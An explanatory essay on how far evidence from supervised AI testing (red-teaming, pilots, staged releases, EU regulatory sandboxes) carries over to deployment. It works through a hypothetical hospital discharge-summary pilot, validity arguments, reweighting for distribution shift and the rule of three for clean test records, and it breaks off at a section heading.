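# What evidence should carry over when an AI system leaves supervised testing

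## What is handed over when supervised testing ends?

Before an AI system goes into general use, its developer, its future users or a regulator often test it for a limited time. During this supervised testing phase, they decide who may use the system and for what, and somebody watches what happens. Deployment begins when the phase ends and people whom the testers do not direct start using the system for its real purpose. The pattern is much the same for medical devices, self-driving cars and general-purpose language models.

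When supervised testing ends, the testers hand over mostly documents: scores, logs, incident reports, and usually a conclusion such as "safe enough to use". The recipients have to work out which findings still hold in their own setting. A finding carries over if it supports a claim about deployment without anyone repeating the test there. Careful testing does not guarantee this, because the claim may concern people or conditions that the test did not include.

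### Four forms of supervised testing

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. The testers choose the attacks and decide what counts as a failure. Some run a fixed list of hostile prompts through a model (AdvBench, a widely cited public list, has 520). Others run "adaptive campaigns" (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*), in which an expert words each attempt based on the last reply. How much of the system people can examine depends on who they are. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a developer's own staff can typically inspect the model's internals and training data, trusted outside auditors get partial access, and independent researchers can only send inputs and read outputs. Red-teaming has no natural end, so it stops when the money or the time before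 launch runs out.

In a pilot, the system does real work in a small part of the place where it may later do all of that work. The developer and the organisation that would use the system normally agree the terms, and the organisation's staff monitor it. The EU's AI Act adds conditions for some pilots, set out as amended in July 2026 in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). To test a "high-risk" system (the Act's category for uses such as border control) in real-world conditions before putting it on the market, a developer needs a testing plan and a national authority's approval. The test may last six months and can be extended once, for six more. Suitably qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. After a serious incident, the developer must fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test.

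A staged release opens a system to successively larger or less vetted groups, for example staff, then invited customers, then anyone who signs up. The developer sets the stages and monitors the system, mostly through usage logs and complaints. The release ends when the last group has access or the developer withdraws the system. Testing and deployment overlap because each group's ordinary use also serves as the test for the next group.

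A regulatory sandbox involves a public authority from the start. The legal definition, reprinted in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), is a "controlled framework" in which developers can build and test an innovative system for a limited time under regulatory supervision. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority can suspend testing if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce. Otherwise the sandbox ends when the agreed period does, and the authority writes an exit report. Developers who keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from fines under the Act. In sandboxes generally, authorities may also relax particular legal requirements during the test, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026),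 so the legal conditions, too, can differ between the test and what follows. But leaving an AI sandbox does not amount to approval, according to the preamble of the European Commission's November 2026 sandbox rules, which Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces.

### A hospital pilot

As a hypothetical example, a hospital buys an AI tool to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines the patient now takes and what follow-up is due. Two wards use the tool for three months, and a clinician checks every draft against the patient's record and corrects it before it goes out. Of the 600 summaries drafted, clinicians correct a medication error in 12 and remove a procedure that never took place from one other. No summary has harmed a patient. The hospital now proposes to use the tool on every ward with lighter review, in which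 clinicians would skim most drafts and check only some against the record.

The two wards tried a specific combination of model version, prompts, tools, safeguards and human review, which together make up the tested configuration. The clinician who reads every draft is as much a part of it as the language model.

Real trials of such tools are sometimes much smaller. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a team at a network of five London hospitals selected 52 hospital stays, used 43 to develop its system and tested it on the other nine. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a trial in Kyoto, physicians worked on six simulated patient records.

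### Evidence and the claims people draw from it

The 600 drafts, the clinicians' edits and the incident log are evidence for the claim that the tool is safe for discharge summaries. What the hospital does later can easily leave that claim unsupported, even though it can't change what happened on the two wards.

Test records for self-driving cars are easy to mistake for an evaluation of their safety. California long required companies that tested such cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, roughly the occasions when a human had to take over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that these figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each company picked its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, and a low figure may reflect easy roads. Raw crash counts can also mislead, since a company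 that drives more miles can have more crashes even if its cars are safer. A study that compared 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with human driving did better because it measured crashes relative to distance, though its conclusion covers only the kinds of road and conditions that the comparison matched. Lin and colleagues treat the amount and conditions of use as part of the claim itself, rather than as details that can be added later.

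The same evidence can also support different conclusions. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital read 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. Both kinds scored about 14 out of 15 for overall quality, but both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. Whether the study shows that the tool is as good as a physician therefore depends on whether "good" refers to the quality score or to the reviewers' trust.

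The invented pilot also has a less visible gap, because its log holds only the errors that clinicians noticed, which may be fewer than the errors the tool made. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the false entry and the least experienced left it in. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) argues that test results do not settle a decision if two systems could produce identical results and yet call for different decisions. A tool that made 12 medication errors, all caught, would leave the same edit log as a tool that made 24, half of them missed. The hospital might reasonably relax its review of the first tool, but it should not do so for the second.

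A more careful claim would state the object, population, conditions, outcome and period, which *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats as the things that can shift between studies. For the pilot, it might read: "With this version of the tool, on these two wards, under full review, clinicians found a medication error in 2% of drafts over three months." That claim is true, but the hospital's proposal needs one about other wards, lighter review and a later period.

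### Three kinds of claim

Most test results support one of three claims: that a failure can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that it stays below some limit. People often treat these claims as the same, although they carry over very differently when supervised testing ends.

The struck-out procedure shows that the tool can invent a treatment. One case is enough, provided that the testers can reproduce it and have ruled out a mistake of their own. Kaur puts a number on the proviso. If the testers' procedure would wrongly report such a failure 1% of the time, a reproduced failure raises the odds that the model is capable of it a hundredfold. The finding does not depend on who the patients were or how many there were. It carries over to every ward that uses the same configuration, and somebody would have to change the system before the hospital could drop it. (On some wards the failure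 may be rarer, of course.)

Rates are harder to carry over. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude 2, it reported that four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%, had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and counted only prompts, so the share of harmful responses among all 1,640 is unknown. Kaur, who uses the case, argues that a harm rate always depends on how the testers attacked, what they scored as harmful and how they sampled, as well as on the model. A rate therefore carries over only to uses that resemble the test in every respect that affects the rate.

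Limits are the claims that people most want and the ones that carry over worst. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of 520 prompts, and the prompts count as independent trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57% for prompts drawn the same way. Extending that limit to other prompts requires a further assumption. Kaur gives an extreme example in which every failure lies in one type of request that the test list almost never includes and real users send constantly. The test finds no failures, but the rate in use is close to 100%, and nothing in the test result rules this out. By the same arithmetic, the pilot's 600 summaries without harm give a limit of about 0.5%, but that limit holds for a tool whose every draft a clinician has checked, and the hospital proposes to remove that check.

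So a bad result from a test will generally carry over better than a good one.

### What changes when the testers leave

The users and the tasks both change. Clinicians on the two pilot wards knew that they were trying something new, but on other wards the tool will be one more piece of software. People also adapt to a system's output and find uses that nobody planned. Vadlamani and colleagues note that teachers use the same models for lesson plans that programmers use for code. With AI agents, new tasks often bring new permissions. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a proposal for reusing test evidence about such agents, gives the example that a test in which the agent could only read data does not justify letting it write data.

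Use usually grows, often enormously. If the hospital discharges 24,000 patients a year, the pilot's 2% medication error rate would mean 480 drafts with an error each year. Wider use also reveals failures that the pilot was too small to show. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 drafts had an 89% chance of never appearing in the pilot's 600, but should occur about five times a year across the whole hospital.

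Oversight tends to shrink when supervised testing ends, because the extra monitoring was what made it a test. The system also changes afterwards, as the supplier updates the model, or someone edits the prompt or reorganises the patient records the tool reads.

Several of these changes produce distribution shift, a term from statistics and machine learning. It covers two situations that call for different remedies. In one, the mix of cases differs between testing and deployment. In the other, the same cases now lead to different outcomes. (Researchers often call these covariate shift and concept shift.) If $P(x)$ is the share of cases of type $x$, and $f(x)$ is the failure rate for that type, the overall failure rate is

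$$R = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x)$$

A change in the mix alters $P(x)$ but not $f(x)$. Suppose 540 of the pilot's drafts were for short, simple stays and 60 were for long stays with many medicines, and each group had 6 medication errors. The failure rates are 1.1% and 10%. If half of the patients in the whole hospital have long stays, the overall rate rises from 2% to about 5.6%, or more than 1,300 drafts a year, even though the tool handles each type of patient as well as before. The hospital can calculate this without a new trial if it recorded the type of stay, although six errors in 60 drafts give only a rough estimate of the failure rate for long stays.

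With the other kind of shift, $f(x)$ itself changes. Suppose the hospital revises its guidance on when patients should restart blood thinners after surgery. The same patient record now requires a different instruction, so a draft that would have been right in the pilot is wrong. Reweighting the old results can't show how often this happens, so the hospital needs new cases. Lighter review also changes $f(x)$ if the outcome of interest is an error that reaches the family doctor, because a faulty draft that a clinician would have corrected during the pilot may now be sent uncorrected.

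Differences in the mix can be large. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another public list, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary traffic, so the comparison cannot show how much the lists differ from what real attackers write.

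### Two opposite errors

The hospital could treat the pilot as valid for ever. Managers would still cite "600 summaries, no harm" two years later, when the tool runs on a new model and staff send most drafts after a glance. This could happen without any dishonesty, because the figure is in the file and, as Vadlamani and colleagues observe of AI companies, competition rewards those who release quickly. *SCAFFOLD* has a useful rule to correct this. If nobody knows whether a condition behind the original finding still holds, the claim counts as unresolved until someone checks.

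Or the hospital could decide that any change voids all the earlier results, and repeat the full three months of testing on each ward and after each update. That takes up clinicians' time, keeps a possibly useful tool from patients, and discards what the hospital has already learned. Staff on the next ward should hear on the first day that the tool can invent a procedure, for example, instead of having to rediscover it.

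The EU's sandbox rules attempt a compromise between the two. A system that leaves a sandbox is not presumed to comply with the law, but authorities must take its exit report "positively into account" and speed up their own assessment "to a reasonable extent", which the rules leave them to define.

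## When does a test result support a claim about later use?

An authority with a sandbox report and a manager with a pilot report both have to decide what the test gives them reason to believe about ordinary use. Exam designers have worked on this problem for decades, since a driving test, for example, is meant to show how people will drive outside the test.

### Validity belongs to a use

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of test results, not to the test itself. On this argument-based approach, whoever wants to use a score writes out every step from the raw responses to the conclusion, states the assumptions behind each step, and checks whether they are plausible. Kane also holds that bolder claims need more support, and that support for an interpretation doesn't automatically extend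 to a use built on it. For example, a school may be right that a score measures reading ability and still be wrong to make the low scorers repeat a year.

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains Kane's steps to people who assess medical staff in simulations. Applied to the hospital pilot, the four steps are assumptions that the clinicians' edits captured the tool's errors (scoring), that the 600 drafts represent what the tool would write under the same conditions (generalization), that the tool will perform in ordinary use as it did in the pilot (extrapolation), and that this performance is good enough to justify the rollout (decision). A bigger pilot helps mainly with generalization. With 6,000 drafts instead of 600, the hospital would know the error rate on its two wards more precisely, but it would know no more about the other wards.

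Cook and Hatala use the PSA blood test for prostate cancer to show that the same measurement can have good support for one use but not for another. The test is reliable, and its results are strongly associated with the disease. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies, and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. The test is still useful for following the disease in men already diagnosed and treated.

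Researchers have since applied the approach to AI. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces it to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease leaves visible marks, and one well-known system agreed closely with eye specialists on stored images. This supports the claim that the software can detect the disease in photographs. The claim that a clinic should refer patients based on the software's results also depends on the clinic's patients, the quality of its images and what its doctors know that the photograph doesn't show.

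Not everyone in educational testing accepts Kane's broad use of "validity". Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of the test is justified. The dispute changes little for the hospital, which has to know whether the 2% error rate is right and then whether 2% is good enough.

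### Describing both ends

Kane's approach depends on the steps forming a chain. Reynolds argues that with AI they often don't, because different people produce the evidence separately. A developer runs a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), a supplier builds a product on the model, a customer studies its own staff, and someone later combines the results into one argument. The results may have little in common except a label such as "legal tasks" or "the model".

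Reynolds's remedy is to describe each end of an inference in five fields, the ones that a careful claim about the pilot had to state: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. This is more prescriptive than Kane's method, which Schilling, as *The interpretation-use argument* notes, criticised as too flexible to be practical. For the hospital, the two ends look like this:

| Field | What the pilot covered | What the rollout needs |
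|---|---|---|
| Object | The tool, with a clinician checking every draft against the record | The tool, with clinicians skimming most drafts |
| Population | Patients leaving two wards | Patients leaving every ward |
| Conditions | Staff who know they are in a trial | Staff using the tool as routine software |
| Outcome | Medication errors that clinicians noticed | Medication errors that reach a family doctor |
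| Period | Three months | The following year or more |

None of the five rows matches. That doesn't make the tool unsafe, but for each row somebody has to show that the difference is harmless or collect new evidence. Bridging evidence comes from a small new study that tests whether an earlier result holds for a changed population, setting or version. For the outcome row, the hospital could have a pharmacist recheck a sample of summaries that clinicians had already approved and count the errors the clinicians missed.

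The population field requires a rule for deciding which cases count, not just a name for them. For example, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that every red-team benchmark fixes in advance which harms, attacks and settings it covers, and that the harms it misses are concentrated in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. A developer could run such a benchmark perfectly and learn nothing about many of its users. The paper calls this the "internal-validity trap" because the test is internally sound and the failure can only be seen from outside it.

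More test cases of the same kind won't close a gap like that. Reynolds borrows the reason from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who imagined that every emerald examined so far has been green. Those observations fit the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses make different predictions only about emeralds that weren't examined before that date. Nobody believes emeralds are grue, but AI test results have more plausible rival explanations. A high score on legal questions fits both "this model is good at legal reasoning" and "this model is good at legal questions when someone supplies the relevant text". To tell which is true, a tester has to withhold the text.

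### How sound studies fail to add up

Reynolds's central principle is that two well-supported inferences don't automatically make a well-supported chain. An evaluator should first check whether the links meet, meaning that the end of one matches the start of the next in all five fields. If they do, the evaluator should check whether support passes across the join. For that, the assumptions behind each link must still hold at the other, and any uncertainty or shared data must stay in the calculation. (Twenty outputs from one version of a model, Reynolds notes, aren't evidence about twenty systems.)

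Reynolds gives a counterexample for each check, both set in a law firm. In one, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and a separate study finds that lawyers reviewing drafts from a research tool catch 99% of made-up citations. However, the tool's search misses a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, on 20% of requests. The benchmark involved no searching, and the review study counted only citations that were in the draft, so both percentages remain accurate even though a fifth of the final memos are seriously wrong. Multiplying 90% by 99% would hide the fact that neither test covered the search.

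Companies selling legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented content) because they draw on an authoritative database. Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues found no published evidence for those claims. When they tested the tools, products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers on more than 60%.

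In the other counterexample, every field matches. Several systems work on the same requests, and those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts. Reviewers catch 90% of the defects across all the systems' drafts. These results don't establish that a high-scoring system plus review gives excellent memos, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of that system's defects. High-scoring systems may fail mostly by leaving out a case, which is hard to spot, and low-scoring ones mostly by inventing citations, which any reviewer catches.

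Reynolds gives no numbers for this case, but suppose that a weak and a strong system write 1,000 drafts each, of which 180 and 20 are defective. Reviewers catch the required 90% of the 200 defects, but these include 175 of the weak system's and only 5 of the strong one's. Someone who applied the 90% rate to each system would expect 18 of the weak system's defects and 2 of the strong one's to survive review. The actual numbers are 5 and 15, so the strong system's memos have more defects after review even though its drafts had fewer.

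In symbols, let $B$ be the benchmark score, $D$ whether the draft is defective and $Z$ whether the final memo is. The chain needs

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\, P(D=d \mid B)$$

The benchmark study gives $P(D \mid B)$, the chance that a draft with a given score is defective. The review study gives $P(Z \mid D)$, the chance that a defect survives review, averaged over all the systems, but the formula requires that chance at a given score, $P(Z \mid D, B)$. Substituting the average is safe if the reviewer is equally likely to catch a defect at every score, but here that likelihood varies with the score.

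The two failures are found and repaired differently. A clerk could find links that never meet by comparing written descriptions, but repairing them usually takes new observations. Finding a join that fails takes someone who knows how the work goes wrong, but old data may be enough to repair it if someone recorded each defect by type. The boundary between the two failures isn't fixed, as Reynolds accepts. If the firm had listed "omitted case" and "invented citation" as separate outcomes from the start, comparing the fields would have revealed the mismatch.

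### A worked legal case

Reynolds then follows one argument from start to finish. The case and all its figures are invented, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence of how any real product performs.

A developer reports that its model scores well on legal reasoning. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario is considering a tool, built on the model, that searches their firm's legal database and drafts a one-page memo. They want to use it for two kinds of question: whether a dismissal clause in an employment contract is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should reasonably get. A lawyer will check every memo line by line.

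The firm develops its prompts and scoring rules on old files. For the test, it sets aside 200 later requests of each kind, all from different clients. Before the tool drafts anything, two lawyers independently list the cases that each memo must cite, so that the tool's search results can't influence the standard. The tool then writes two drafts per request, one normally and one after the firm has added similar-looking but irrelevant cases to the search results. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and scorers who don't know which draft is which count the defects before and after review. A memo is defective if a cited source can't be found, if a cited passage doesn't support the point, or if a required case is missing.

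The firm also fixes its decision rule in advance. It will tolerate a defect rate of 3% after review. The results support a claim if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation whose source cannot be found. They defeat the claim if the lower bound is above 3% or if any final memo contains such a citation. Any other result leaves the claim unresolved.

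| Request and search condition | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
| Dismissal clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | Defeated |

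One defect in 200 memos supports the claim, but two don't, because with two the firm can't rule out a true rate slightly above its limit. The firm has too little data. By the same calculation, two defects in 210 memos would have supported the claim. The firm may collect more cases with irrelevant material added, but it may not count the ordinary cases towards the total, because they are evidence about a different condition.

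Review was not reliable enough on notice periods, where 18 defects in 200 got past the reviewers, as did two citations that led nowhere. The tool's drafts were only moderately worse on notice periods than on dismissal clauses, with 52 defects against 38. The reviews differed much more, leaving 18 defects on notice periods and 1 on dismissal clauses. So even within one office, evidence that lawyers catch the tool's defects on one kind of request doesn't carry over to another.

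The firm could have missed this by averaging over both kinds. If only one request in twenty concerned notice, the firm's overall defect rate would be about 0.9%, well within its tolerance, even though 9% of the memos on notice were wrong.

The result supports a claim only about further dismissal-clause requests that meet the same written criteria, with the same version of the tool and the same review. It doesn't cover another office, a lighter review or a later version (Reynolds would have the firm retest after a significant update). The study also hasn't shown that the developer's benchmark predicts anything about this work, because the firm tested one tool with one benchmark score, which couldn't account for why some memos failed and others didn't. To find out whether scores predict defects, somebody would have to run several systems on the same requests.

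This hardly matters for the firm's decision, because the firm has direct evidence from its own files. Reynolds calls this replacement, meaning that local evidence takes the place of the argument from the benchmark instead of completing it. Studies can also converge, when separate lines of evidence bear on the same claim without relying on each other. People tend to call all of these, as well as a true chain, "benchmark plus local validation", and so they credit the benchmark with what the local study showed.

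### Carrying a rate to a new mix of cases

Some gaps between testing and use don't require a new trial. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may use a result from one population to calculate what it implies for another, which they call transportability. They complain that researchers writing about how to generalize from studies mostly list "threats", things that might go wrong, and seldom state the assumptions under which generalizing would be valid. They suggest that citing threats makes an author look prudent, while stating an assumption explicitly invites criticism.

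Their opening example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect there will probably differ. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, nobody has to repeat the trial. The researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. For a simple rate, this is the weighted sum that gave the hospital's error rate for a different mix of stays, in new notation:

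$$P^*(y) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\, P^*(z)$$

where $P(y \mid z)$ is the rate of outcome $y$ that the test found in group $z$, and $P^*(z)$ is that group's share of the new population. (Pearl and Bareinboim write it for causal effects, with $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ in place of $P(y \mid z)$. The $do(x)$ means that the experimenter assigns treatment $x$, as opposed to observing who happens to take it.)

For the hospital, suppose in round numbers that the tool makes a medication error in 1% of drafts for routine cases and 10% of drafts for hard ones. When hard cases are 10% of the mix, as in the pilot, the overall rate is

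$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%$$

If hard cases are 40% of the mix across the whole hospital, it becomes

$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 4.6\%$$

The hospital can get the new mix from existing records, but it also needs the pilot's results for each group, because the overall 1.9% is not enough by itself.

Reweighting assumes that the rate within each group stays the same, and Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily this assumption fails. Suppose the trial had recorded people's language skills instead of their age. Skill doesn't influence the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the language younger, a New Yorker at a given skill level is probably younger than an Angeleno at that level and will respond differently, so the effect within each skill group differs between the cities. If the two cities also have the same age distribution,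 the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If skills differed because the cities' age distributions differed, the result would need some adjustment. When nobody has recorded age, the data can look identical in both cases.

The hospital could make the same mistake by using length of stay to decide which cases are hard. Patients on the pilot wards may stay long because they are on many medicines, while patients on an orthopaedic ward may stay long because they are waiting for a place in a care home. "Long stay" would pick out hard drafts on the pilot wards and easy ones on the orthopaedic ward. The groups should also be based on something the tool doesn't change. If staff sorted drafts by how long the clinician took to read them, the tool's wording would affect which group a draft fell into, and the simple formula would no longer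 apply.

Data alone can't settle whether a result transfers, so Pearl and Bareinboim want researchers to draw their assumptions in a "selection diagram". Arrows show what influences what, and a square marks each mechanism that may differ between the two populations. Leaving off a square means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both, and a critic can see and dispute that assumption. Given a diagram, formal rules determine whether the result transfers and by what formula, but they can't establish whether the diagram is right.

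### When the rate within a group changes

A change in the mix may explain little of why results differ between places. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), which examines studies that researchers repeated at several sites, cites a 2023 finding that measured differences between participants accounted for less than 10% of the disagreement between sites. The paper also finds that measurable differences explain too little, but argues that they can still help predict how well an effect will generalize. These studies are of people, and AI systems may behave differently, but the findings are a reason to treat a reweighted figure as provisional until someone has checked a few cases in the new setting.

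In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on models that sort customers' requests by intention and pass a request to a human when unsure. Before such a model goes live, its developers can use labelled examples to certify its precision. In this study the certified precision was at least 90%, meaning that the model correctly handles at least nine in ten of the requests it doesn't pass on. The certificate applies only to traffic like the examples. Priye and colleagues changed the traffic in two ways to see whether the certificate would still hold.

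In one set of trials, the researchers increased the share of requests that fit none of the system's categories from about 6%, as in the evaluation data, to 30% of traffic. The unchanged system's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true proportions repaired the drop, raising precision to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of requests itself. When the researchers had to estimate the proportions, as a real operator would, the system handled 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

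In the other trials, the researchers kept the requests the same but changed the right answers, so that a fraction of the cases the system had got right with high confidence became errors. Reweighting can't correct for this because it compares old and new inputs, and when the inputs haven't changed, every weight equals one. With 5% of those cases altered, a fresh set of labelled examples restored precision to 91.3%, but the system could then handle only about half of the requests. With 10% altered, no run produced a certificate, presumably because the change alone had used up the whole allowance for errors. Relying on monitoring wasn't much protection either. A monitor with labels for 5% of the traffic detected a shift of 2.5% within its first 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

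Suppose patients on the hospital's new wards take drugs that the tool handles badly, so its error rate on hard cases there is 15% instead of 10%. The true overall error rate is then 6.6%, but the formula still gives 4.6%, and adding more drafts from the original wards would not correct it. A clinician who checked a few hundred hard cases on the new wards would have a good chance of noticing the higher error rate.

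Defining the groups more finely, by drug or by specialty, makes it more plausible that each group behaves the same everywhere, but it leaves fewer examples in each. Priye and colleagues calculate that if a system's true error rate is 5% and the limit is 10%, an 80% chance of certifying a single group requires 179 examples. Certifying fifty groups at once requires 450 examples for each, or 22,500 in all. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, each of the fifty groups requires 13,407. A hospital pilot of 600 drafts is enough to certify two or three groups at most.

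### Does anything ever carry over?

No two settings match in every respect, so these demands may seem to rule out applying any test result to later use. Cook and Hatala concede that, strictly speaking, evidence applies only to the purpose, setting and people for which it was collected. Likewise, if every mechanism in one of Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams is marked with a square, no experimental finding transfers. If findings normally failed to transfer, there would be little reason to test anything before deployment.

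Both frameworks allow some differences between the test setting and the setting of later use. Cook and Hatala recommend asking which differences could plausibly affect the result and how much harm a wrong decision would do. They accept old evidence when it comes from similar contexts or holds up across varied ones. Reynolds accepts a difference if someone can show that it doesn't undermine the claim, so the hospital wouldn't need a new trial just because one ward is on a different floor.

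Reynolds's main reply is that narrow claims can still be made, and that they can be enough to act on. The law firm can start using its tool for dismissal clauses but not for notice periods. Developers of self-driving cars already limit their claims in this way. Lin and colleagues describe the "operational design domain", the roads, weather and traffic for which a company evaluates its system, and say that any conclusion beyond it needs new evidence. Mukundan and colleagues argue that when the evidence does not fully support a claim, a regulator should require a remedy such as narrowing the permitted use, collecting more evidence or withdrawing the claim.

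A firm that can't afford a trial as elaborate as the one with 400 requests can still gather direct local evidence. It could audit a modest number of closed files, log incidents and do a shadow run, in which the tool works on live cases but its output affects nothing. Reynolds accepts this as support for a limited, conditional use, so long as the firm records what it still doesn't know. The full trial is expensive because the claim it supports is broad and precise. By this standard, the hospital could probably extend the tool to similar wards straight away if it kept the full check on every draft. Before moving to the lighter review, it would need a study that scored the same drafts before and after a skim.

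This seems to me a good answer to the objection for common failures, but it has weaknesses, which Reynolds acknowledges. People can rescue almost any failed claim by narrowing it until it passes, and declaring the claim before the test only limits this. There is also no evidence yet that organisations that audit their arguments this way make better decisions, so Reynolds proposes a comparative study.

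Rare and serious harms are harder to assess, because there is too little local evidence as well. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 drafts would probably not have appeared in the pilot's 600, and it is even less likely to appear in a local study of 200 memos.

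## How much does a clean pilot or red-team record prove?

A test with no failures may mean that the system never fails or that it fails too rarely for the test to detect. If the trials are independent and equally likely to fail, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of sessions. It gets through one session with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ sessions in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of $p$ that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely, so the upper limit is the $p$ for which

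$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n sessions with no failures is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean sessions, the limit is 0.1%. At that rate, the system would fail 10,000 times in its next 10 million sessions, and the clean pilot doesn't rule that out. Lowering the limit to 10 failures in 10 million sessions would take 3 million clean sessions.

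The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above 0.1% would have failed at least once in the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%. To estimate that chance, an assessor also needs to judge how likely such a low rate was before the test.

The rule assumes testers notice every failure. If reviewers catch only a share $s$ of them, the limit rises to $3/(sn)$, so missing half the failures doubles it from 10,000 possible failures to 20,000. The rule also assumes testers count the whole test. A team that fixes each fault as it appears can use only the sessions since the last fix as its $n$.

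### What counts as a trial

Three thousand sessions are rarely 3,000 independent trials. Suppose 100 people used the system 30 times each. Someone who asks for much the same letter every day is nearly repeating one trial, so their 30 successes are little more evidence than one success. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of sessions, $n$, by a "design effect", $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of sessions per user and $\rho$ measures how alike one user's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

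| How alike one user's results are | Effective number of trials | 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ($\rho = 0$) | 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Slightly alike ($\rho = 0.1$) | 769 | 0.39% | 39,000 |
| Identical ($\rho = 1$) | 100 | 3% | 300,000 |

The correction is rough for rare failures. More seriously, testers can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean record, because they need some failures to see whether they cluster. They have to argue for a value from what they know about the work, or be cautious and count users instead of sessions.

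In the hospital pilot, some failures may depend on a ward's habits, such as how its staff write up medicines. For those failures, each ward counts as one trial, so the pilot has two trials rather than 600. The approximation is inaccurate when $n$ is that small, but the exact equation gives a limit of 78%. In other words, if 78% of wards had the problem, two wards picked at random would both be free of it about one time in twenty. Testing fifty drafts on each of twelve wards would have lowered the limit to 22% with the same total number of drafts.

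In the worst case, a longer clean record can weaken the argument that a system is reliable. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene to avoid danger. They calculated the lowest confidence that the evidence supports when the assessor isn't sure that successive decisions are independent. As clean decisions accumulate, this confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero. Even unreliable software is likely to have a long clean run if conditions stay easy, and eventually easy conditions become the better explanation of the record.

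Once a system has failed, the kind of failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad compared an assessor who knows only that the software failed with one who knows whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. With no failures, both reach the same conclusion. After one failure, the less informed assessor may decide that a fairly modest run of clean decisions would restore confidence. In one example, the assessor who knew the kind of failure needed about a thousand times as many, and under weaker starting assumptions no number was enough.

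### Very low failure rates

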